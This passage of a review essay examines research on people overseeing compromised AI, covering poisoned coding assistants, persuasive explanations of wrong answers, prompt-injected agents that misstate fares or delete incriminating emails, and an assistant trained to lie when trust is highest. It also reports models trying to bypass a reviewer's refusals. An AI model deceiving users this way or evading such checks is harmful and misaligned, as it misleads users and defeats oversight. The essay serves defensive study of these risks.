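Asking for security at the start can reduce insecure code. In an online experiment by Yardim and colleagues, 80 freelancers wrote code to store passwords. Of the 40 who were not asked to store them securely, 32 first submitted code that left the passwords readable, compared with 9 of the 40 who were asked. Telling freelancers to use AI did not significantly weaken this effect. OpenSSF (2025), an open-source security foundation, recommends putting security requests in a standing instruction file that the assistant reads every time. This should reduce ordinary mistakes, but none of these studies tested whether it would counteract a model's poisoning.

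A suggestion's origin is harder to trace because a model's output usually draws on many examples. Developers can still check who supplied the model and what software packages the code would install. Assistants sometimes invent package names, and an attacker can register an invented name and fill the package with malicious code. Developers can catch this by confirming that a package is established and comes from a known publisher. They can catch other problems by comparing suggestions with official documentation, as some of Oh's participants did to correct insecure code.

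A second reviewer helps only if that person looks for something the first one missed. The security specialists in Oh's study show that expertise alone is not enough when the goal is to finish the task. Mousavi and colleagues had two people with security experience check every program separately against a list of known mistakes, and their findings agreed almost perfectly. They found flaws that most of the people who wrote the programs had not recognised, though their agreement does not prove that they found every flaw.

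Few companies could review all their code so carefully. Glas and colleagues warn that the volume of AI-written code can overwhelm reviewers, and a tired reviewer may approve any code that works. Companies could keep the work manageable by requiring a second review only for code that handles passwords, encryption keys, database queries or system commands. This would have covered every flaw that Oh and colleagues planted.

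## Readers persuaded by explanations of wrong answers

Someone who asks an AI a medical or legal question may have only the answer and its explanation to judge by, whereas a developer can at least run code an assistant wrote to see whether it works. Language models explain most of their answers without being asked, and the explanation can be just as fluent when the answer is wrong.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, treat this as a security problem. In what they call an adversarial explanation attack, the attacker shapes only the explanation that accompanies a wrong answer. The attacker could change the prompt that sets a clinical tool's style of explanation, tamper with the model's training, or rewrite the explanation in software between the model and the user's screen.

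An attacker who can change only a model's explanations depends on the model making mistakes. Suppose the model is wrong 1% of the time, and more persuasive explanations raise the share of wrong answers that users follow (*b*) from 50% to 60%. The attack then causes one extra bad decision per 1,000 answers. It would do far more damage if combined with an evasion or poisoning attack that made the model give wrong answers.

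### The trust miscalibration gap

Fan and colleagues measure the attack's success by the trust miscalibration gap. For a given question and style of explanation, this is

mean trust under the adversarial explanation − mean trust under the benign explanation.

In their experiment the benign explanation always supported a right answer, so people who can tell right answers from wrong ones should produce a large negative gap. A gap of zero means people trusted right and wrong answers equally, and a positive gap means they trusted wrong answers more. The gap does not measure the level of trust, because someone who rates everything 1 and someone who rates everything 7 both have a gap of zero. Jacovi and colleagues test for warranted trust in a similar way, by checking whether trust falls when a model gets worse.

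The 205 participants came from a US university and an online work platform. Each saw 40 multiple-choice questions with an AI's answer and explanation, and 30 of the answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for each rating. A language model had written the explanations, and the researchers had removed those that another model rated least trustworthy.

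In a sample question about how the body keeps food out of the airway, the AI answered that the epiglottis moves upward, when it folds down over the airway. The explanation compared the epiglottis to a "smart lid" and cited a standard physiology textbook.

| Main reason for the rating | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 | −0.06 |
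| Prior knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 | −1.29 |
| Attitude to AI | 4.03 | 3.98 | +0.05 |

People gave the explanation as their reason for about 65% of ratings, whether the answer was right or wrong. Ratings based on the explanation hardly differed between right and wrong answers, while ratings based on prior knowledge differed by more than a point.

### Trust that failed to fall

The average gap was negative, although Fan and colleagues write of a positive one. Across all ratings, wrong answers averaged about 4.4 and right answers about 4.8. The experiment therefore shows that trust fell too little when the answer was wrong, not that persuasive explanations raised trust above the level for right answers.

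The difference of 0.06 in the first row of the table was not statistically significant, but that alone does not prove that the two averages are equal. The confidence interval runs from 0.05 points in favour of the wrong answers to 0.18 in favour of the right ones, so a large difference is unlikely.

A more serious problem is that participants gave their reason along with the rating. People who recognised a wrong answer from their own knowledge would probably have given knowledge as the reason, which would leave the first row with those who had not recognised it. A small gap in that row would then be partly due to this sorting. The first row also includes people who found the explanation unconvincing, since the same option covered convincing and unconvincing explanations.

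The experiment cannot separate the effect of an explanation's wording from the effect of the answer's correctness, because every adversarial explanation came with a wrong answer and every benign one with a right answer. Participants might have trusted the wrong answers just as much with a plain explanation. Testing whether persuasive wording increases trust in wrong answers would require showing participants the same wrong answer with plain and with persuasive explanations.

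The study also measured ratings rather than decisions. The sample question asked participants how much they trusted the explanation, and they lost nothing by trusting a bad one. Three quarters of the answers were wrong, far more than most people would tolerate in a real tool, and this may have lowered trust in the right answers too. The survey warned participants whenever they left the page, and the researchers excluded those who left more than five times. Participants therefore could not easily look anything up, so the results apply best to people who have no means of checking the answers.

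### Harder questions and less familiar fields

The gap varied much more between kinds of question than the overall average suggests.

| Questions | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Medium | 4.79 | 4.88 | −0.09 |
| Hard | 4.73 | 4.53 | +0.20 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |
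| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 | −0.08 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |

People could tell right answers from wrong ones on easy questions, but they trusted the wrong answers slightly more on hard questions. Fan and colleagues suggest that people defer to the AI when they are less sure of themselves. The questions may also have contributed, since writers of multiple-choice tests pick wrong options that look plausible. The positive gap in medicine is the most worrying figure for a defender, because a patient who believes a wrong answer about a drug could be harmed.

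The researchers conclude that younger people, people with less education and people who already trust AI are the most vulnerable. Among 18-to-24-year-olds, trust in wrong answers was only 0.14 points lower than trust in right ones, compared with about 0.5 to 0.6 points lower in most older groups. The gap was about 0.2 to 0.3 points among people without a bachelor's degree and 0.5 to 0.6 among those with one. But people with a master's degree trusted wrong answers as much as people who had finished only high school did (4.38 and 4.37). They trusted right answers more (4.97 and 4.63). Education seems to have helped people recognise right answers without making them warier of wrong ones.

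The claim about initial trust fits the data poorly. People who strongly trusted AI at the start had the largest negative gap, at −1.17, but there were probably only about five. Those who somewhat trusted AI gave wrong answers the highest ratings, averaging 4.80. The tests comparing fields and user groups also assume that ratings are independent, although each person gave dozens, so the differences look more certain than they are.

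Trust fell by about 0.2 points over the 40 questions. Ratings did not measurably depend on whether the previous answer had been right or wrong. Fan and colleagues also report that trust fell from 4.1 after one detected attack to about 2.0 after ten in a row. However, they counted any rating from 1 to 3 as a detection, so this probably shows mostly that people who give low ratings keep giving them. It is weak evidence about what happens when an attacker manipulates trust over a series of decisions.

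The most persuasive explanations read like expert advice. They had a neutral tone, cited authorities or statistics, and used reasoning that suited the field. Flattery and sympathy generally did worse. The exact ranking of styles is less reliable, because there were 126 combinations of techniques and each received only about 45 ratings of wrong answers on average.

### Whether explanations help people judge answers

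Two other experiments recorded whether people accepted right and wrong answers, which gives the two measures of behaviour, *a* and *b*. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions with answers from a fictional AI. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 people to judge an AI's answers to science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. In both experiments, half the answers were wrong.

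| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted (*a*) | Wrong answers accepted (*b*) | *a* − *b*, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kim and colleagues** | | | |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Clickable sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |
| **Palod and colleagues** | | | |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
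| The model's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Kim and colleagues got negative figures because they chose questions that most people get wrong, so the AI's wrong answers often matched what people already believed.

The explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by 4.6. The second increase is overreliance, but people could still be better off with explanations. At those rates, explanations would improve people's overall accuracy unless more than about 70% of the AI's answers were wrong. If accepting a wrong answer did ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, explanations would help only when fewer than about 19% of answers were wrong. An ordinary tool's error rate should stay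 below that, but an attacker may be able to push it far higher on the few questions that matter.

Clickable sources were the only addition in that experiment that reduced acceptance of wrong answers when shown alone. Only about 28% of people given sources without an explanation clicked on one, but 45 participants later wrote that they had rejected the AI's answer when it conflicted with the sources. This result differs from the finding that citations made wrong answers more persuasive because the sources in the 2025 experiment were relevant, mostly accurate, real pages that people could open. A citation that nobody can follow only makes an answer look better supported. Some participants in the 2025 experiment said that the presence of sources alone made an answer more credible, which an attacker could exploit by adding links that few people would open.

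People also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself. One explanation put more than two thirds of South America's population in Brazil, then gave the figures as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. Readers could spot this error without knowing anything about Brazil. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and the researchers had not introduced the contradictions deliberately, so those questions may have differed in other ways. An attacker who edits explanations would remove contradictions first.

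### Longer explanations and visible reasoning

People may take the length of an explanation as a sign of quality, although a longer explanation also gives them more to check. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was correct. Longer explanations raised their confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The models are now old, but the finding is about how people read.

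The researchers measured this by how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would score 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations, 0.57 with only the model's answer and how sure it said it was, and about 0.59 to 0.60 with the models' ordinary explanations. The models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78, so it contained useful information about likely errors that the explanations did not convey.

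People were better at judging which answers were right when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, so that answers included "I am not sure" when confidence was low. This did not help them answer the questions correctly, because they lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Numerical confidence displays can also convey this information, but an attacker who controls the text can make a wrong answer sound certain.

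Palod and colleagues found that showing people reasoning traces, the intermediate text that some models produce before answering, raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Participants judged 60.4% of answers correctly whether they saw traces or arguments for and against an answer. Palod and colleagues describe traces as persuasive but not informative, and say that only the arguments really helped people tell right from wrong, but their figures don't support so sharp a contrast.

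Their measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was also highest when people saw no explanation (47.3%) and lowest when they saw two-sided arguments (40.9%). With 25 people in each group and four wrong answers per person, chance would often produce a difference about as large as the seven-point drop in acceptance of wrong answers. Two-sided arguments are still promising, but an attacker who controlled the explanation could omit or weaken the case against the answer. The opposing argument would have to come from a system the attacker had not compromised.

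The way reasoning is laid out may also affect whether readers notice its errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people reasoning in six formats and planted a single error in some of the examples. With plain step-by-step reasoning, people found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of the sound examples. With the most popular format, which 26% of people preferred overall and which set out a plan before carrying it out, the figures were 57.1% and 19.2%. Each figure probably rests on about 25 answers or fewer, so the two false-alarm rates may differ by only three answers. The gap in finding errors is larger and less likely to be due to chance.

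These readers did much better than those who judged the exam answers, probably because the planted errors were easier to see. They were wrong calculations or claims that contradicted the question or an earlier step. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that people had the most trouble detecting errors when a step was missing. It also found that trust depended mainly on whether people agreed with the model's answer, even when the reasoning was flawed. An attacker would therefore do better to leave out an inconvenient step than to include a false one.

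### When checking is cheaper than solving

People do not always use evidence that would expose an error. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues had 218 people rate six job applicants with help from an algorithm. Its suitability scores were accurate for three applicants and 40 points too low for the other three. Half the participants also saw a bar chart showing how each qualification had affected the score.

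The charts for the wrong scores contained visible mistakes. One showed English skills counting against an applicant whose CV, on the same page, described them as fluent. Participants who saw the charts still stayed closer to the wrong scores than those who did not. When the scores were accurate, the charts made little difference. These results are stronger evidence than trust ratings because they measure how far people moved their own judgement. Participants who saw the charts also felt they understood the algorithm better.

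The CV was an independent check on the chart, but anyone who had read it closely enough to find the mistake had already done most of the work needed to rate the applicant. Lim and colleagues draw on Fok and Weld, who argue that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer, and on Vasconcelos and others, who found that people verify only when the effort is low enough.

An explanation can save readers money by making answers cheaper to check. Suppose that acting on a wrong answer costs $500 and working out the answer oneself costs $20. Redoing the work is then worthwhile only if more than 4% of answers are wrong. If an explanation lets the reader check the answer for $2 and catch 80% of errors, checking is worthwhile once the error rate exceeds 0.5%. But if an attacker polishes the explanation until the same $2 check catches only 10% of errors, the threshold rises back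 to 4%.

An explanation supports warranted trust when checking it takes less work than solving the problem and a wrong answer leaves a fault that the reader can see. An AI that says a lease forbids subletting can point to the clause, which takes a minute to read when the whole lease might take an hour. If the clause says something else, the reader can see the error. But if the explanation omits an exception in another clause, the reader will see nothing wrong, so a tenant with a lot at stake should still search the lease for other mentions of subletting.

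Fan and colleagues propose that a separate system look up every citation and figure in an explanation and mark those it cannot verify, but they have not tested this. The system would catch invented references, but looking up the textbook cited for the epiglottis answer would only confirm that the book is real. The system would also have to check whether the book supports the answer and show the reader the passage.

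## People working through a compromised AI agent

A reader who doubts an AI's explanation can refuse to act on the answer, but an AI agent acts on its user's behalf. An agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a company's files. It works through a task in many steps and often shows the user only the finished booking, report or reply.

Delegating a task also changes what the user pays attention to. Someone who receives an unexpected email has a reason to ask whether it is safe, but someone who has told an agent to handle their email mostly wants to know whether it has finished. In a prompt injection, the attacker's hidden instructions reach the agent, and the user gets the result from an agent they chose. The user may never open the page or document that contained the instructions, and so would not see the kinds of clues people learn to look for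 in phishing emails.

### Nine tasks with compromised agents

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to this kind of deception. They recruited 303 people online, of whom about 87% used language models frequently or every day and 39% worked in IT or other technical jobs. Each person completed three of nine everyday or professional tasks with an agent that the researchers had compromised. The attacks altered the material the agent read in five tasks, its memory in three and one of its tools in the remaining task. The agents ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which the researchers chose partly because their attacks worked on it 98.9% of the time, so nearly every participant would encounter a successful attack.

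In the travel task, the user asks the agent for the best way to make a journey. The agent looks up the fares of competing ride services, compares them clearly and recommends a service. One fare is $10 too high, which makes the service the attacker favours look like the better deal. The reasoning is sound apart from that figure, and the surest way to find the error is to look up the fare somewhere else.

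Everyone also received one of three warnings. Some saw a single disclaimer at the start, and others saw a small icon and a reminder beside every response. The rest got an alert that interrupted their work when the agent produced suspicious output, and they had to acknowledge it before continuing.

Before the tasks, 97.0% of participants said they trusted AI systems at least moderately to complete tasks accurately, and 75.3% were confident that they could spot problems in the output.

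### Noticing something odd and identifying an attack

For each task, participants said whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. Li and colleagues counted both "yes" and "unsure" as perceiving the attack. These participants then described what had seemed wrong, and counted as identifying the attack only if they correctly explained how it worked. With the one-time disclaimer, 8.6% perceived the attack and 2.7% identified it.

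| Warning | Everyone who perceived the attack | Technical professionals | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Reminder with every response | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

The paper's abstract gives 8.6% as the result for all participants, but the figure across the three groups is 14.1%. Both are probably percentages of tasks, not people. The paper also reports that 85 participants, or 28% of the sample, perceived an attack, which makes sense if many of them noticed one attack and missed the others.

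The 2.7% figure understates how many people would have avoided harm, because a traveller who finds the fare odd and looks it up avoids the loss even without knowing what caused the error. Some travellers who were merely unsure might have booked the wrong ride anyway, so 8.6% is too high. Correct identification matters more for reporting, since someone who takes the false fare for an ordinary AI mistake is unlikely to report it.

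Like the truck experiment, this one included an attack in every condition, so it could not measure how often people suspect an uncompromised agent. Some of the 8.6% may have been reacting to ordinary flaws in the agent's writing.

Li and colleagues also describe a gap between knowing about a risk and acting on it. Participants rated the attack in a medical task the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, yet perceived only 7.3% of the attacks in that task. However, the sample questionnaire reveals the manipulation before the question about its severity. If the medical questionnaire did the same, the ratings show what participants thought after learning of the attack and are weak evidence of what they knew while working.

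### Experts and sceptics

Technical professionals perceived slightly fewer attacks than other participants under all three warnings. When the agent recommended a malicious software package, none of the professionals noticed a problem, compared with 8.1% of the others. Li and colleagues suggest that experts judge the quality of an agent's output and assume that the process behind it is sound. That would fit the behavior of the security specialists who accepted a poisoned coding assistant's suggestions.

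The evidence that expertise makes people more vulnerable is weak. The overall gaps are only three to four percentage points, and the paper reports no significance test for them. The researchers also gave the two programming tasks and the medical task to people with relevant backgrounds, so professionals may have faced a harder mix of tasks. The evidence on education is stronger. People with a master's degree or doctorate perceived 4.6% of attacks, compared with 10.7% for people with less education (p = 0.0028). At the least, neither technical skill nor education protected people in this experiment.

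Li and colleagues argue that a "security mindset", a habit of questioning what the agent does, protects users. Average trust before the tasks was 3.68 out of 5 among people who perceived an attack and 3.96 among those who did not. But the researchers did not measure the mindset separately. They attributed it to the people who perceived an attack, so the label partly restates the result. When the paper instead divides participants by initial trust, the low-trust group perceived 8.2% of attacks and the high-trust group 8.3%.

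Trust in the agent during the task was much more strongly linked to perceiving attacks. People with low trust in the output perceived 23.2% of attacks, compared with 7.0% for those with higher trust. But they rated their trust after seeing the output, so noticing an attack may have caused the low trust.

How people used the output may be a better guide to who notices attacks. Participants who said they relied on their own judgement perceived 19.6% of attacks, compared with 14.1% for all participants, which implies about 11% for the rest. Having experienced or heard of problems with AI may also help. People who definitely or possibly had this experience perceived 9.5% of attacks, compared with 5.0% for people who did not. They were nearly as confident in their ability to spot errors as people without such experience, so confidence was a poor sign of who would notice an attack.

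### Six ways to miss an attack

From participants' comments, Li and colleagues derived six patterns of thought that left people open to deception. The most basic is task-focused tunnelling, in which people concentrate so hard on the job that they notice little else. Partial verification means checking the first few results and accepting the rest. One student said, "I only checked the first few things". In vigilance degradation, people gradually become less careful after good experiences.

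In the remaining patterns, people judge risk poorly. With utility override, they see a security risk but accept it because the agent saves them so much work. With algorithmic adherence, they assume that an agent that performs well must also be secure. With transparency preference, they take a security warning as a sign that the system is well made, so the warning raises their trust.

Several of these habits make sense when errors are accidental. For example, checking the first few applicants in a ranked list gives a fair idea of how often the agent makes random mistakes. But an attacker who wants one applicant to win needs to corrupt only that applicant's entry, so a sample of the others will look fine.

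Li and colleagues propose that the patterns build on one another, starting with an impressively useful agent and ending with a user who has stopped judging its work. This is plausible, but the evidence consists of comments from sessions of about 40 minutes. Testing it would require following the same users for weeks and recording how much they check the agent's work.

### Warnings that interrupt

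Only 24% of the people shown the disclaimer remembered noticing it. More people noticed the reminder, and even more noticed the alert. The share who correctly identified the problem rose from 2.7% with the disclaimer to 17.2% with the alert, although the alert may have helped people describe the problem as well as find it.

Li and colleagues conclude that warnings should interrupt users. The alert clearly did better than the disclaimer, but it beat the reminder by only five percentage points, a gap small enough that it could easily be due to chance. The results tables list 60 people in each group, though the description of the design gives about 100 people in all three groups. The study's design also ruled out false alarms, which are common among phishing warnings.

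Many people who saw the reminder or the alert but still missed the attack came away trusting AI more, and one said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Among people who got the alert, those who missed the attack rated the experience 4.59 out of 5 for pleasantness, compared with 3.96 for those who perceived an attack. Li and colleagues cite the high rating as evidence that users value useful interruptions, but it looks more like false reassurance because it came from the people the alert had failed to help.

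The alert's benefit depended heavily on the task. It raised perception from 6.3% to 40% when the agent wrote cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% when it searched the web, but only from 7.9% to 15% in the travel task and from 9.3% to 15% in an email task. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking, and therefore recommend warnings that interrupt users and make checking easy. Each task probably had about 20 people in the alert group, so 15% would be three people and 40% would be eight.

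Effort may not be the whole explanation. The manipulated cover letter contained an oddly spelled word that anyone could see, while the email agent deleted the messages that would have exposed it. An alert can prompt people to look for evidence, but they can't find what has been deleted. The alert would have been far more useful if the email program had kept its own record of everything the agent sent and deleted.

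### Practising on simulated attacks

Li and colleagues suggest that their platform could serve as a flight simulator for security, where people learn from attacks that cannot hurt them. Their main evidence is that, among participants who perceived an attack while using the reminder or the alert, over 90% said they would be more cautious in future. The paper's introduction describes these participants as deceived users, but the results show that they had noticed an attack, which already put them ahead of most participants, and the people who most need the practice are those who noticed nothing.

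Participants also reported this caution at the end of a study about compromised agents, when it was the obvious answer. It may fade quickly once they are busy, and it may extend to sound tasks as well as compromised ones. A proper test would give some people the practice and others an unrelated exercise, then assess both groups weeks later on a mixture of sound and compromised tasks. The driving experiment that compared attack training with a placebo programme is a good model.

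### Overseeing an agent at work

Users can also watch an agent while it works and stop it when something goes wrong. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared this with people doing the tasks themselves. The researchers built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern (a design that manipulates visitors, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share their data). Twenty-two people completed eight tasks alone and supervised eight done by Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a web browser. They supervised by watching recordings. Letting a recording play on counted as approving the agent's action, and skipping the task counted as refusing.

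When supervising Operator, people avoided the manipulation more often on ten of the 16 websites, equally often on four and less often on two. Average avoidance across the sites rose from 72% to 85%. This is weak evidence for human oversight, because in an earlier test Operator had avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations by itself and stopped to ask the user in the other five.

| | People working alone avoided it | People supervising Operator avoided it |
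|---|---|---|
| 11 sites that Operator handled safely by itself | 90% | 98% |
| 5 sites where Operator stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |

On the 11 sites in the first row, supervisors only had to leave the agent's good choice in place, so the agent was responsible for much of the success. On the other five, the outcome depended on the supervisor's answer, and supervisors failed to stop the manipulation almost half the time. That was still better than people did when working alone. However, on a site that wrongly implied visitors had to register, only 25% of supervisors avoided the trap, compared with 40% of people working alone. Each figure for a single site comes from about a dozen people or fewer.

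People also noticed less when they supervised the agent. They reported noticing no manipulation 66% of the time, compared with 59% when they worked alone, and several said they had looked only at the product the agent picked. Eight people described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

In this study, the websites were designed to mislead but the agent was not, so supervisors could trust its written plan. After a prompt injection, the plan may also be deceptive. Supervisors who read the plan but skipped the web page, as some did in the study, would then be the easiest to fool.

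### How often injections now succeed

Li and colleagues' participants expressed more trust in the agents than was warranted, since nearly every attack could divert them. Newer models are much harder to divert. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in material it read, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The security firm Gray Swan also tested both models with 1,810 selected attacks. When attackers had 15 attempts at each scenario, their estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol.

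Anthropic's models show similar progress. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a general test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In September 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external injection benchmark. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the release of a successor two months later.

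Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and criticised Anthropic for reporting this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. An update can therefore make an agent more vulnerable while its user still trusts it because of how the previous version performed.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that OpenAI's percentages measure how often attacks succeeded in its test environments, not the probability of a real breach. They therefore don't give a particular user's chance of harm. Attackers can also target many people at once. If 10,000 agents read the same malicious page and 0.21% of them followed its instructions, the attacker would divert 21 agents.

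How much checking is worthwhile for a single user depends heavily on the agent's robustness. Suppose that one page in 1,000 contains an injection and that following it costs $5,000. An agent that follows 98.9% of injections loses its user an average of about $4.95 for each page it reads, while one that follows 0.21% loses about one cent. The comparison is rough because the two rates come from different sets of attacks. The user may see the same chat window with either agent. In Li and colleagues' platform, changing the model takes one edit to a settings file, and trust that stays the same after such a change is unwarranted.

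### Requests for approval

Agents can also do damage without being attacked. OpenAI tests its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and records outcomes such as unauthorised payments. By default, the model also gets a confirmation policy, which specifies when it should pause for the user's approval. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy cut the overall rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, and unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's overall rate was already low and fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and its data leaks did not fall.

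These tests concern what the model does, but a request for approval helps only if the user answers it well. Tang and colleagues warn of "blind approvals", in which people confirm an action without seeing what the agent inspected or which alternatives it considered. Their participants nearly always agreed when the agent asked. Repeated requests make this worse through approval fatigue, the counterpart of alert fatigue among security analysts, because each request takes attention and almost all are harmless. If an agent asks 40 times a day and each answer takes 15 seconds, the user spends ten minutes a day on approvals. If one request in 10,000 results from an attack, the user will approve harmless requests for an average of about 250 days between malicious ones.

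An agent that asked for permission only before paying, deleting files or writing to someone new might ask three times a day, so the user would have time to read each request. Participants in Tang and colleagues' study wanted roughly this arrangement. They were happy for the agent to fill in forms and search through settings, but wanted to make purchases and other important choices themselves.

Tang and colleagues recommend that the request show which parts of a page the agent read, which options it considered and which suspicious features it found. This would help with an honest agent, but if the agent is compromised, the essential facts need an independent source, as a car's status light does. A payment service can display the real recipient and amount, and an email program can display the actual address and attachments, for the user to compare with the original instruction.

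Even good requests leave ordinary users to spot suspicious actions, which few people can do. VentureBeat quotes Simon Willison, the researcher who coined the term "prompt injection", as saying that it is unfair to tell non-programmers to watch for such actions. Li and colleagues' results support his view, since their mostly well-educated participants used AI often and still missed most of the attacks.

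### Limits that work when nobody is watching

An agent without permission to send email cannot leak private messages by email, even if its user is distracted. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, an agent booked a medical appointment and then a flight, and it included details of the user's heart surgery in the airline's form. Keeping the data for the two tasks separate would have prevented this. But when participants chose the protections they wanted, separating data and permissions between applications was the least popular of the five main options, at 31.7%. Real-time warnings were the most popular, at 61.1%. Developers who followed these preferences would put most of their effort into warnings, the protection that demands the most from users.

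Another program can also do some of the reviewing. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model examines certain commands that would run outside a restricted area and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. The agent has to respect the refusal. In OpenAI's tests at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around refusals 5% of the time and Astra never did. A reviewing model can make mistakes too, so a fixed limit is safer for any power the agent doesn't need.

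Limits on what an agent can do remain useful as models improve. Simon Willison describes a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts failed to make an email agent reveal a secret. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had explicit rules against revealing it. Willison still advises against using such agents where a successful injection could cause irreversible damage. For the same reason, it is safer for agents to save drafts, move deleted files to a recoverable folder and pay from an account with a low balance.

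Permissions offer much less protection against bad advice. In six of Li and colleagues' nine tasks, the harmful output was a document, assessment or recommendation that the agent was allowed to produce. The travel agent only had to state a false fare, and the user would have acted on it. The booking screen could expose that error by fetching both companies' fares directly and showing them before the user pays.

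## Teams whose trust is manipulated over repeated decisions

A prompt injection needs to fool an agent's user only once. When people use the same system for a long series of decisions, an attacker can also manipulate their trust over time. The attacker can have the system give good advice until people rely on it, and then use it to mislead them. Alternatively, the attacker can make a good system fail where people are sure to notice, so that they abandon it, much as too many false alarms make people ignore a phishing detector.

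### An assistant that learns when to lie

In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) tested the first approach on 75 university students in teams of three. Each team played 25 rounds of trivia with an AI assistant. In each round, the players answered a question alone, saw the AI's answer and discussed it. Each player then divided influence points among the three players and the AI. The team earned the points it had placed on whoever was right, and then learned the correct answer. Because the points determined the team's score, they measure how much players relied on the AI, not just how much they said they trusted it.

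For the first ten rounds, the AI was right 75% of the time. From round 11, it tried to lower the team's score, and it knew the correct answer and each player's choice. When it lied, it backed the wrong answer of the player with the best record so far, which gave the lie a credible supporter. When all three players were right, it agreed with them. The researchers made that rule to simplify the computation, but the rule also kept the AI from telling lies that nobody would believe.

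A lie lowers the score now but reduces the AI's influence later, while a true answer has the opposite effects. The AI compared these options by predicting how the players would divide their points after each possible sequence of lies and true answers. It used one of two models of trust. The first came from psychology and was based on counts of the AI's successes and failures. The second was a small neural network trained on how earlier players had behaved.

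### How teams and language models fared

Teams scored lower under attack than in the first ten rounds. The drop was significant for the 13 teams that faced the neural-network attacker (p < 0.01) but not for the 12 that faced the psychological attacker (p = 0.12). The neural-network attacker also did significantly more damage than the psychological attacker (p < 0.05).

Players gave the neural-network attacker's answers fewer and fewer points, so they noticed that something was wrong. Musaffar and colleagues conclude that the players noticed only after significant harm, even though the game revealed the right answer every round. The players did not learn to favour their best teammate or to discount their worst. They also gave the AI more points on hard questions, where they were least able to catch a deliberately wrong answer.

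Some of the loss probably came from losing a good adviser rather than from being deceived. The players seem to have been right about 42% of the time before the attack, far less often than the helpful AI. If they put 40% of their points on the AI, they would earn about 55% of the maximum while it was helpful and 25% when it was always wrong. If they ignored it completely, they would earn 42%. So even a team that detected the attack immediately would have scored less than before. Comparing these teams with others that played the last 15 rounds without an AI would have separated the two effects.

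The researchers also replayed the games to four language models, which had to divide the points themselves. The models saw the players' answers, past results and chat, but not the questions. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better than the human teams, while DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o3-mini and 4o-mini did slightly worse. The attack significantly hurt all four, especially the two reasoning models, R1 and o3-mini, partly because they had done best without it. All four models are now out of date, but the result is still useful because they lost points even though their instructions warned that a teammate might be giving wrong answers on purpose. The human players had no such warning.

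### Errors chosen to make people give up

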